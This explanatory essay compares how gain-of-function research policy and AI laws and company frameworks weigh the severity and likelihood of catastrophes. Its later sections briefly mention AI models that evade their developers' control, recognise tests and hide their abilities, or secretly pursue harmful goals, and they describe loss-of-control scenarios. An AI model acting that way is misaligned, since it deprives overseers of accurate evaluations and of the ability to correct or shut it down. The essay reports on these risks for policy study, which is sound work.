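Klotz then assumed that an infection would have a 10% chance of causing a pandemic, and that the pandemic would kill 140 million people, with the virus infecting a fifth of the world and killing a tenth of those infected. That comes to 4,200 expected deaths, or 14 a year for each laboratory. Klotz wrote that no ethics board would approve a study on human subjects that it expected to kill 14 people a year.

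But Klotz used Fouchier's estimate for only half of the calculation. With Fouchier's highest figure for the chance of wider spread, 0.003% instead of 10%, the expected toll falls from 4,200 deaths to about one. Fouchier made this objection in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (2015). He also said that only a little over a handful of laboratories did such work. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) cites a count of 14 in 2017.

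Fouchier called 140 million deaths an "apocalyptic" scenario at odds with past influenza pandemics, but the 1918 influenza is usually thought to have killed a larger share of the world's population, around 50 million of 1.8 billion people. That is equivalent to about 190 million of 7 billion. Fouchier conceded that his tenfold factor needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some bird flu strains, and that safety measures could not stop someone from stealing a virus and releasing it.

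### Measuring risk against natural viruses

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for some of these experiments until it had a better assessment of the risks. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, along with a separate ethical analysis. The government's advisory board on biosecurity drew on this work for its recommendations, according to its draft report (NSABB, 2016).

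Gryphon's researchers compared the risk from altered viruses with the risk from natural ones instead of estimating either in absolute terms. They used fault trees to model laboratory accidents, much as Norman Rasmussen's team had for reactors, and epidemic models for the outbreaks that could follow. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016), a summary for the advisory board, reported that an influenza virus that spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of patients would pose a greater risk of a global pandemic than any natural strain yet found. Every other combination of traits would be less dangerous than the 1918 virus.

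Single changes mattered much less, and their effect depended on the virus. Making bird flu more transmissible between people greatly raised the risk, because natural strains do not spread well enough to cause a pandemic. Making the 1918 strain more transmissible added few deaths unless people kept up social distancing, because the virus already infects most of the people it can reach. The researchers could not convert better spread between ferrets into a reproduction number for a human city, so part of the severity estimate was guesswork too.

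Casagrande also compared accidents with theft. A thief who secretly infected a member of the public would be much more likely to start an outbreak than an infected laboratory worker, whose employer monitors exposures. Such an event would need to happen only once every 50 to 200 years to match the risk from accidents. The board could use this break-even rate without knowing the real rate of theft. Casagrande judged, from past incidents, that theft deserved as much attention as accidents.

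The NIH had also asked for absolute figures. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, explain why the team could not give reliable ones. Most accidents begin with human error, but the team found only one set of measurements of human error from biological laboratories and had to borrow rates from the aerospace and nuclear industries. The United States had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents, or even of how many high-containment laboratories it had.

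Gryphon did offer a rough illustration. About 100 laboratories, most of them working on seasonal influenza, had reported no infections in 20 years, but if three had gone unnoticed, such laboratories might cause a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz (2015) objected in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* that long intervals make an activity sound safe when the harm could be enormous. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites Gryphon's estimate of the annual probability of a pandemic from an American laboratory accident as 0.002% to 0.1%, a 50-fold range. For deaths from an escaped natural influenza strain, it cites 4 million to 80 million, a 20-fold range.

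Officials can use a comparison with natural viruses to decide which experiments to worry about most, but not whether any of them is safe enough. Ritterson and Casagrande say the lack of absolute numbers left the acceptable level of risk unresolved and distracted people from the policy questions.

### Five sets of rules

The 2014 pause covered research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. At first it affected 18 of the more than 250 NIH projects on those viruses. It ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework under which its own experts reviewed the riskiest proposals before funding decisions were made.

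In May 2024 the government issued a broader policy that took effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy. The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July, more than a year after the order.

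| Rule | Words about harm | Words about likelihood | Effect on a covered project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | "enhanced pathogenicity and/or transmissibility" | "reasonably anticipated" | No new funding |
| 2017 framework | "significant morbidity and/or mortality" | "likely", "reasonably anticipated" | Extra review |
| 2024 policy | "moderate to severe disease" | "likely", "reasonably anticipated" | Extra review |
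| 2025 order | "significant societal consequences", seven outcomes | "could result" | Funding suspended |
| 2026 policy | "significant negative societal consequences", seven outcomes | "could result", "substantial risk" | Ban or outside review |

The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy are changes that an experiment might make:

- The agent becomes more harmful. This includes making mirror organisms, which are built from mirror images of life's normal molecules.
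- It weakens immunity or defeats a vaccine.
- It resists drugs or evades detection.
- It becomes more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread.
- It infects different species or tissues.
- People, animals or plants become more susceptible to it.
- Researchers recreate an extinct or eradicated agent.

These describe types of change. The policy describes the amount of harm as "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, or trade losses in an important farm commodity. It sets no threshold in deaths or dollars.

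The words about likelihood mostly concern the chance that an experiment will produce a dangerous agent, which experts can often judge from the biology. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the health department for never explaining what "reasonably anticipated" meant. The 2024 policy defined it as an outcome that relevant experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood", even if they were far from certain. The 2026 policy gives "has the potential" the same definition but leaves "substantial risk" undefined.

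No definition in the table gives a figure for the chance that the agent would escape, the main point of disagreement between Fouchier and his critics. Reviewers under the 2017 framework could consider a laboratory's safety record when deciding whether to fund a project. Under the 2026 policy, good containment does not make dangerous research eligible. A project's safety plan must change the experiment to avoid a banned result, and officials state that the plan is not a way to let such research go ahead. The American worst-case calculation for chemical plants likewise gives no credit for better training.

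The policy uses the word "could" without saying how improbable a consequence must be before it no longer counts. Somebody who believed Fouchier's figure might therefore say that a virus from his laboratory could not cause a pandemic in any practical sense.

### How officials classify a project in 2026

The policy places a project in one of two categories. Dangerous gain-of-function research "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. Federal agencies may not fund it. Potential dangerous gain-of-function research could possibly lead to the same outcomes and consequences, and agencies may fund it only after an outside review. The steps are:

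1. Before applying for money, the scientist in charge decides whether the project fits either category and confirms the decision in writing.
2. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the same institution, with at least five members who know the field, weigh its risks and benefits. If an agency is considering the proposal, they write a fuller assessment and a safety plan.
3. The agency checks the scientist's classification and looks for projects that scientists or institutions have missed.
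4. A single national review body, made up of officials and specialists in fields from microbiology to law enforcement, examines each potentially dangerous project. It should make a recommendation within 90 days.
5. The agency decides whether to fund the project.

Suppose a team wants to find out whether a bird flu strain can become airborne in mammals. The project is ineligible for funding because it seeks to make the virus more transmissible and the result could cause a pandemic. Another team wants to grow the same strain to test a new drug, and experts think the virus might become resistant to it. The review body could recommend funding this second project if the team used a weakened strain instead.

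Scientists must keep checking whether their work has become dangerous gain-of-function research after they receive funding. If it may have, they must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists have declared harmless. Agencies can request a faster review in a public health emergency or for national security. The government also bars funding for any life-science research in countries it lists as a concern.

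The ban applies only to federal funding. The U.S. government encourages companies that pay for their own experiments to follow the rules but does not require it, though institutions that receive federal funds must report any privately funded work of this kind. The government acknowledges that stopping all such research would take legislation. It gave agencies until October 2026 to establish the review body and institutions until January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the new system is in place.

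### Objections and the government's case

Many virologists complained that the 2025 order could cover routine work, and the 2026 policy is open to the same objection. Its seven outcomes come almost word for word from a 2012 policy, which applied them to 15 named agents and toxins and required oversight rather than banning the work. The new policy applies them to any microorganism or infectious material that can harm a person, an animal or a plant, or spoil food or equipment. Almost any laboratory that studies drug resistance could produce one of the outcomes, so the policy's scope depends almost entirely on what reviewers consider a significant consequence.

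Some of the listed outcomes also have medical uses. Casagrande reported that altering which species a coronavirus infects was critical for developing animal models of human disease, and that making viruses resistant to experimental drugs was critical for getting those drugs approved. Making a heavily weakened virus more virulent was critical for testing the safety of some vaccines. The government replies that the policy does not prohibit essential medical products. Reviewers are instructed in a footnote to weigh such benefits, but it doesn't specify how large a benefit would have to be to justify the work.

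Fouchier complains that critics single out altered viruses when many of their arguments apply equally to natural ones. Gryphon's results partly support him. Most of the altered strains it considered were less dangerous than the natural 1918 virus, yet a rule based on alterations can ban work on a weaker strain without restricting experiments with existing stocks of the 1918 virus. Gryphon's worst combination, a highly transmissible virus with a fatality rate of 5% or more, is much narrower than the policy's list.

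Biosafety specialists see the lack of an accident record as a bigger gap. Ritterson and Casagrande recommended a national database of accidents and near misses, like the one airlines have used since the 1970s, and the advisory board agreed. Neither the 2017 guidance nor the 2026 policy created one. The government can therefore ban experiments for what they might produce without learning how often laboratories have accidents.

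Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people without a personal stake to direct risk assessments, but under the 2026 policy the scientist applying for funding is the first to classify the work. The audits and the national review body are meant to correct for this.

The government's main argument is that the potential benefits of some research are too small to justify its potential risks, wherever scientists do it. Officials also describe the policy as a move from lists of agents to a risk-based approach. This change has a clear advantage because a list can't name a virus that nobody has made yet.

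However, severity alone does not show that the benefits are too small. Suppose a research programme would save an average of 20 lives a year, and a virus that escaped from it would kill 20 million people. Expected deaths would equal lives saved if the yearly probability of escape were one in a million. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate for a single laboratory is 100 times higher than that, and Fouchier's highest is about 33,000 times lower, so the calculation does not settle the dispute.

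The ban is easier to defend if scientists can get most of the benefit in other ways. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that the money for these experiments could instead pay for other influenza research, vaccines or surveillance. If those alternatives are nearly as good, a ban gives up little, and Rawls's conditions for concentrating on the worst case are much closer to being met. This argument is more persuasive for experiments that make bird flu airborne than for those that test whether a virus resists a drug. A policy that covers both has to rely on reviewers to tell them apart.

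### What carries over to AI

The 2026 policy contains one provision on AI and computer modelling. It allows federally funded scientists to build models and use them to design new biological agents, unless the project involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The ordinary rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make a designed agent that fits either category. The White House science office must also convene a group of agencies to monitor developments that combine biology and AI. The provision creates no new duties for a company that trains an AI model able to design viruses.

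For grant applicants, this puts the check at the point where a design becomes a physical virus. It does not cover people outside the funding system who use the same model.

AI developers could borrow the policy's practice of sorting projects by their possible results before work begins. Reviewers can ask whether a planned model might guide a novice through making a virus, just as they now ask whether an experiment might make a virus airborne. Neither question requires a forecast of how many people would attempt an attack. Asking early is useful because some results cannot be undone. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that a published method remains available forever. The same is true of an AI model once people have downloaded it.

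But a virologist usually plans a few changes to one virus, whereas a developer trains a general model on a huge range of material. Knowledge that helps a student understand virology may also help an attacker. Developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training, and users may find more abilities after its release. A ban that applied whenever there was a "substantial risk" of a dangerous ability might cover nearly every large new model, while a ban that applied only if the developer was seeking that ability would cover almost none.

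Virologists face a milder version of this problem, since they cannot be sure how an altered virus will behave until they have made it. The 2026 policy requires them to stop and report when a result surprises them. An AI developer could do the same during training and testing, but stopping work would not recall a model that thousands of people had already copied.

Banning a general AI model would also sacrifice more than the 2014 pause did. The pause left more than 90% of the NIH's projects on the three groups of viruses untouched, while withholding the model would prevent its use in medicine, education and everything else. Private companies train the leading AI models, and they would not lose a grant by breaking a rule about federal funding. Several of these companies instead test for particular abilities during and after training, and add safeguards when a model reaches a set level.

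## How do AI laws and company policies use severity?

Three American states define an AI catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The companies that build the leading models use other figures or none. Almost all of these definitions also include wording about likelihood, which often affects the outcome more than the figures do.

### The American state laws

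The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to harm on that scale in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
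- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the three versions virtually identical. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

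The list of conduct excludes some very harmful events. If hackers black out a city using an AI model that they direct throughout, the attack fits none of the three descriptions, however many people die. The money figure also covers less than it seems to, because the laws count only damage to property or loss of it. Much of the $2.9 billion cost of the three-day, 4-gigawatt blackout described earlier is lost production. New York's law excludes falls in company share prices, and none of the three laws makes clear whether lost business income counts.

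Computing power and revenue, not the harm figures, determine which companies must comply. The laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most duties fall only on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise their assessments when they release a model. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028. A company that meets these duties may release its model even if it assesses the risk as high.

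Legislators changed both the figures and the wording of these thresholds during drafting. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The first version of New York's RAISE Act also used 100 people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The change from 100 to 50 hardly matters for a pandemic, because Righetti's lowest estimate of the average toll of a large epidemic, 400,000 deaths, is thousands of times higher than either figure.

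The change in wording matters much more. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the earlier New York bill covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. An epidemic with a 0.3% annual chance is not a probable consequence of releasing a model, but it could be a foreseeable one. None of the three laws defines "foreseeable" or "material", so a court might have to decide whether a chance of 0.3%, or 0.01%, is material.

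### The European code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each major risk. Companies can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act, which defines risk by the same two factors. The Code gives no number of deaths or euros, and signatories may state their estimates in words such as "moderate" or by pairing a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

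Companies must then define tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They add a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that fail, and may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. Each company sets its own criteria and has to justify them. The code can therefore stop a release, which the American laws can't, but it lets each company decide how much harm is too much.

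The code also mentions the precautionary principle, for risks where scientific data are too poor for a full assessment. Under the code, this means only that companies should consider trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. That is far weaker than the versions of the principle that would ban an activity until someone proves it safe.

Severity alone plays a larger role after something has gone wrong. Companies have 2 days to report that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or property. Nobody has to estimate how likely the harm was, because it has already happened, but someone still has to assess whether the model helped cause it.

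### What the companies count as catastrophic

OpenAI uses two definitions of severe harm. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the California law and the European code, covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. The older *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the company's own approach, reserves "severe harm" for the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An incident that caused $5 billion in property losses but no deaths or injuries would meet the first threshold and fall well below the second.

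The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives no general figure for "catastrophic risk". It uses the term in its plain meaning, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves the legal definitions to separate documents. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, however, a footnote sets the scale at events comparable to Covid-19 or worse. Covid-19's recorded death toll is about 140,000 times the figure in the state laws.

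In a September 2025 update to its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) described a dangerous level of manipulative ability as one that could reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm combines likelihood and severity, so a model could reach this level by making a disaster either more likely or worse. The update does not give a number for "severe".

| Document | Level of harm | Words about likelihood | What follows |
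|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | "foreseeable and material" | Published framework, incident reports in 15 days |
| RAISE Act, New York | The same | "foreseeable and material" | Published framework, incident reports in 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois | The same | "foreseeable and material" | As in New York, with yearly audits from 2028 |
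| European Commission code | No figure | "probability", "reasonably foreseeable" | No release unless the company judges the risk acceptable |
| OpenAI, legal framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | "foreseeable and material" | No release until safeguards reduce the risk enough |
| OpenAI, own framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "plausible", "meaningfully" | Safeguards before release, or during development at the highest level |
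| Anthropic | Covid-19 or worse for new weapons, otherwise no figure | "significantly", "serious potential" | Safeguards and published risk reports |
| Google DeepMind | "severe", no figure | "expected harm" | A review of the safety case before release |

### From a harm to an ability

A company cannot test whether its model will kill 50 people or several million. It can test whether the model helps somebody with a particular task. Companies therefore convert the harm they want to prevent into a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they add safeguards. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

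1. Choose a harm that would be intolerable, such as an epidemic with millions of deaths.
2. Describe how somebody could cause it, from getting the materials to releasing the virus.
3. Find what now stops most people, such as the skill needed to make the virus.
4. Work out what help from a model would remove that obstacle.
5. Test for that help, with exams, trials on people, or experts who try to misuse the model.

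A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it can significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. It crosses OpenAI's equivalent if it gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Neither definition depends on how many people would want to do this, so a model that meets either one would cross the threshold even if nobody did.

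Likelihood affects the earlier steps instead. OpenAI gives biological tests priority because biological threats could do more harm, which is a judgement of severity. It does less work on nuclear weapons, which could also kill millions, partly because an attacker would need fissile material and specialised equipment. That is a reasonable judgement about how likely such an attack is to succeed, though it doesn't include a probability.

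The method works less well when the route from ability to harm is long. Anthropic has a threshold for models that can automate AI research. It would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, probably because of automation. Faster research can't be converted directly into a number of deaths. Anthropic is concerned that all the other dangerous abilities could then arrive very quickly, so the threshold is an early warning.

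### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Tests may not show whether a model has crossed a threshold of this kind. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. Anthropic's policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and the third level applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this ability in every earlier model, but announced that it could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4. It applied the third-level safeguards as a precaution, without having concluded that the model had the ability.

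Part of the evidence was a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, while those with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as high. The trial did not test whether people could carry out their plans, but the result made it hard to argue that the model was safely below the threshold.

Anthropic had already shifted the burden of proof in October 2024, when it replaced fixed tests with a requirement to show that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Under that rule, doubt about a model's ability leads to more safeguards, whereas it would have led to none under a rule that required proof of danger. The doubt concerned only what the model could do, not how many people would try to misuse it.

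The safeguards included tighter protection against theft of the model and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests about weapons and block the answers. They were fairly cheap. An Anthropic study published earlier that year found that classifiers of this kind made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and raised computing costs by about 24%. Suppose such safeguards cost $100 million a year and halved the chance of an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people. At $10 million per death, they would break even if the chance of the epidemic without them were one in 125,000 a year. Withholding the model altogether would have cost far more, so the probability needed to justify it would have been much higher.

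Anthropic did use likelihood to limit the precaution. Eight days before the release, it changed its policy so that third-level security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It said that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees would be able to steal it.

The model may have been less dangerous than the planning trial implied, since the AI models of that summer did not measurably help novices in the 153-person laboratory trial. Adding safeguards slightly too early was a much smaller mistake than adding them too late would have been.

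### What has happened to the approach since

OpenAI soon reasoned the same way. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definite proof, and its legal framework now describes this practice as a general safety margin. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its own framework. OpenAI has since released Astra models to the public.

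Anthropic moved away from fixed levels in February 2026. Its rewritten policy no longer specifies in advance which controls future models would need, because the company had found such lists too rigid. Anthropic still uses the third-level safeguards for the weapons threshold and has committed to maintain or improve them. For more dangerous abilities, the policy recommends that all developers make a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting those recommendations alone. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

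*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the employee who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, says that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company would not follow, but raises the concern that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If a company may revise a threshold when it becomes burdensome, the threshold protects the public less than its wording suggests.

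The new policy makes Anthropic's judgments about likelihood public. Anthropic must publish regular reports on the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, states that severe hidden misalignment, in which a model secretly pursues harmful goals, is "very unlikely" and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. Readers can challenge these claims, but without numbers they cannot tell whether "very unlikely" means 1% or 0.001%. For an outcome as bad as Covid-19 or worse, that difference could determine whether to release the model.

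Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, and that developers and governments can change the size of the risk. This is a fair objection to treating the likelihood of a catastrophe as a constant. It also means that a company's own estimate of the risk depends partly on promises about its future conduct.

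### Should thresholds include a probability?

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of GovAI argued in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that companies should start from the amount of risk they will accept. A risk threshold might state that a model must not raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Such a threshold is more principled than a capability threshold because it is defined in terms of what people care about and lets them compare AI with other dangers, but it is harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They thought regulators had the most legitimate claim to set the acceptable level of risk.

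To see how the conversion works, suppose a company decides that its model must not add more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic that kills a million people. Suppose also that ten million science graduates might misuse the model, that one in ten million people able to make a virus would release it each year, and that a fifth of releases would cause such an epidemic. If the model enabled an extra 1% of the graduates to make a virus, it would add 100,000 capable people, 0.01 releases a year and 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance. The company would therefore have to act once the model enabled an extra 0.5% of them.

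If attempts were ten times rarer, the limit would be 5%. The capability threshold therefore depends on the rate of attempts, which is the number analysts have the least evidence for. The threshold may also be too low to test. A trial with about 75 people in each group could not reliably distinguish a success rate of 5% from one of 10%, let alone detect an increase of half a percentage point. Publishing the calculation is still useful because it shows what rate the company assumed. A company that simply chooses "significant help" as its threshold has also accepted some level of risk, but outsiders cannot see what it is.

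The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has favoured capability thresholds because there is little data on severe harm from AI, which makes direct estimates of risk unreliable. Developers can test capabilities before anybody is hurt. Its members have another reason to avoid publishing risk estimates, since they would have to defend them.

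Researchers at SaferAI think the companies could do much more. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies had stated a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or said which abilities would make them pause development.

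These scores measure what the documents contain, so a company could raise its score by publishing a probability it had no good way to check. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. But the complaint about pausing does not depend on anyone estimating a probability, because a company can say in advance which test result would make it stop, just as a chemical plant can set the pressure that opens its safety valve.

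The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development, objects to the tests themselves. In *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024), its researchers Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argued that tests can establish the minimum a model can do but not the maximum, because someone may later find a better way to use the model, or the model might recognise a test and hide its abilities. They added that tests cannot reliably predict the abilities of the next model. MIRI has since proposed an international agreement that would limit the computing power used for training and ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which the state laws begin to apply.

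OpenAI accepts part of this argument, since its legal framework treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound. As models improve, their developers will be unable to rule out a growing number of dangerous abilities. A rule that requires safeguards whenever this happens will apply to nearly every new model, so the decision will depend on whether the safeguards work. MIRI's objection is weaker for biological misuse by novices, where researchers can run trials with real people, and stronger for an AI system acting on its own, which might influence the evidence about itself.

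### Ranking loss-of-control scenarios by cost

Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct an AI system or shut it down, has no history from which to estimate a rate. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, ranked scenarios by severity without giving likelihoods. They collected 40 scenarios from earlier publications and found only 12 concrete enough to estimate a cost for. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and they used each scenario's figure for both its severity and its persistence.

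The highest estimate is more than four times the world's annual economic output and about 18,000 times the lowest. If a given sum of money would reduce the probability of either scenario by the same proportion, spending it on the costlier one would prevent more expected harm unless that scenario were more than about 18,000 times less likely. People can make this comparison without knowing either probability, but they need some view of how the two compare.

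The ranking is much less informative for scenarios with similar estimated severity. Estimates for well-studied blackouts vary several-fold depending on whether they include lasting economic damage, and loss of control is far less familiar. A scenario estimated to cost $2 trillion may therefore be no worse than one estimated to cost $1 trillion.

Using one figure for both severity and persistence also groups together losses that planners would need to prepare for differently. At the 3% discount rate used earlier, a permanent loss of 1% of world output costs as much as losing a third of one year's output. Emergency supplies would help with the one-year loss, while the permanent loss would call for ways to regain control or prevent the loss altogether. A separate estimate of how long each scenario lasts would distinguish them.

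The 28 scenarios without a cost estimate are a bigger problem. Stix and colleagues left them out because their descriptions were too vague, which has no clear connection with how harmful the scenarios would be. Some of the worst outcomes may be the hardest to describe, so the top-ranked scenario is only the worst of those that somebody has described in enough detail. The ranking is a good guide to which of the 12 scenarios to study further, but a poor basis for dividing a budget among them or for ignoring the other 28.
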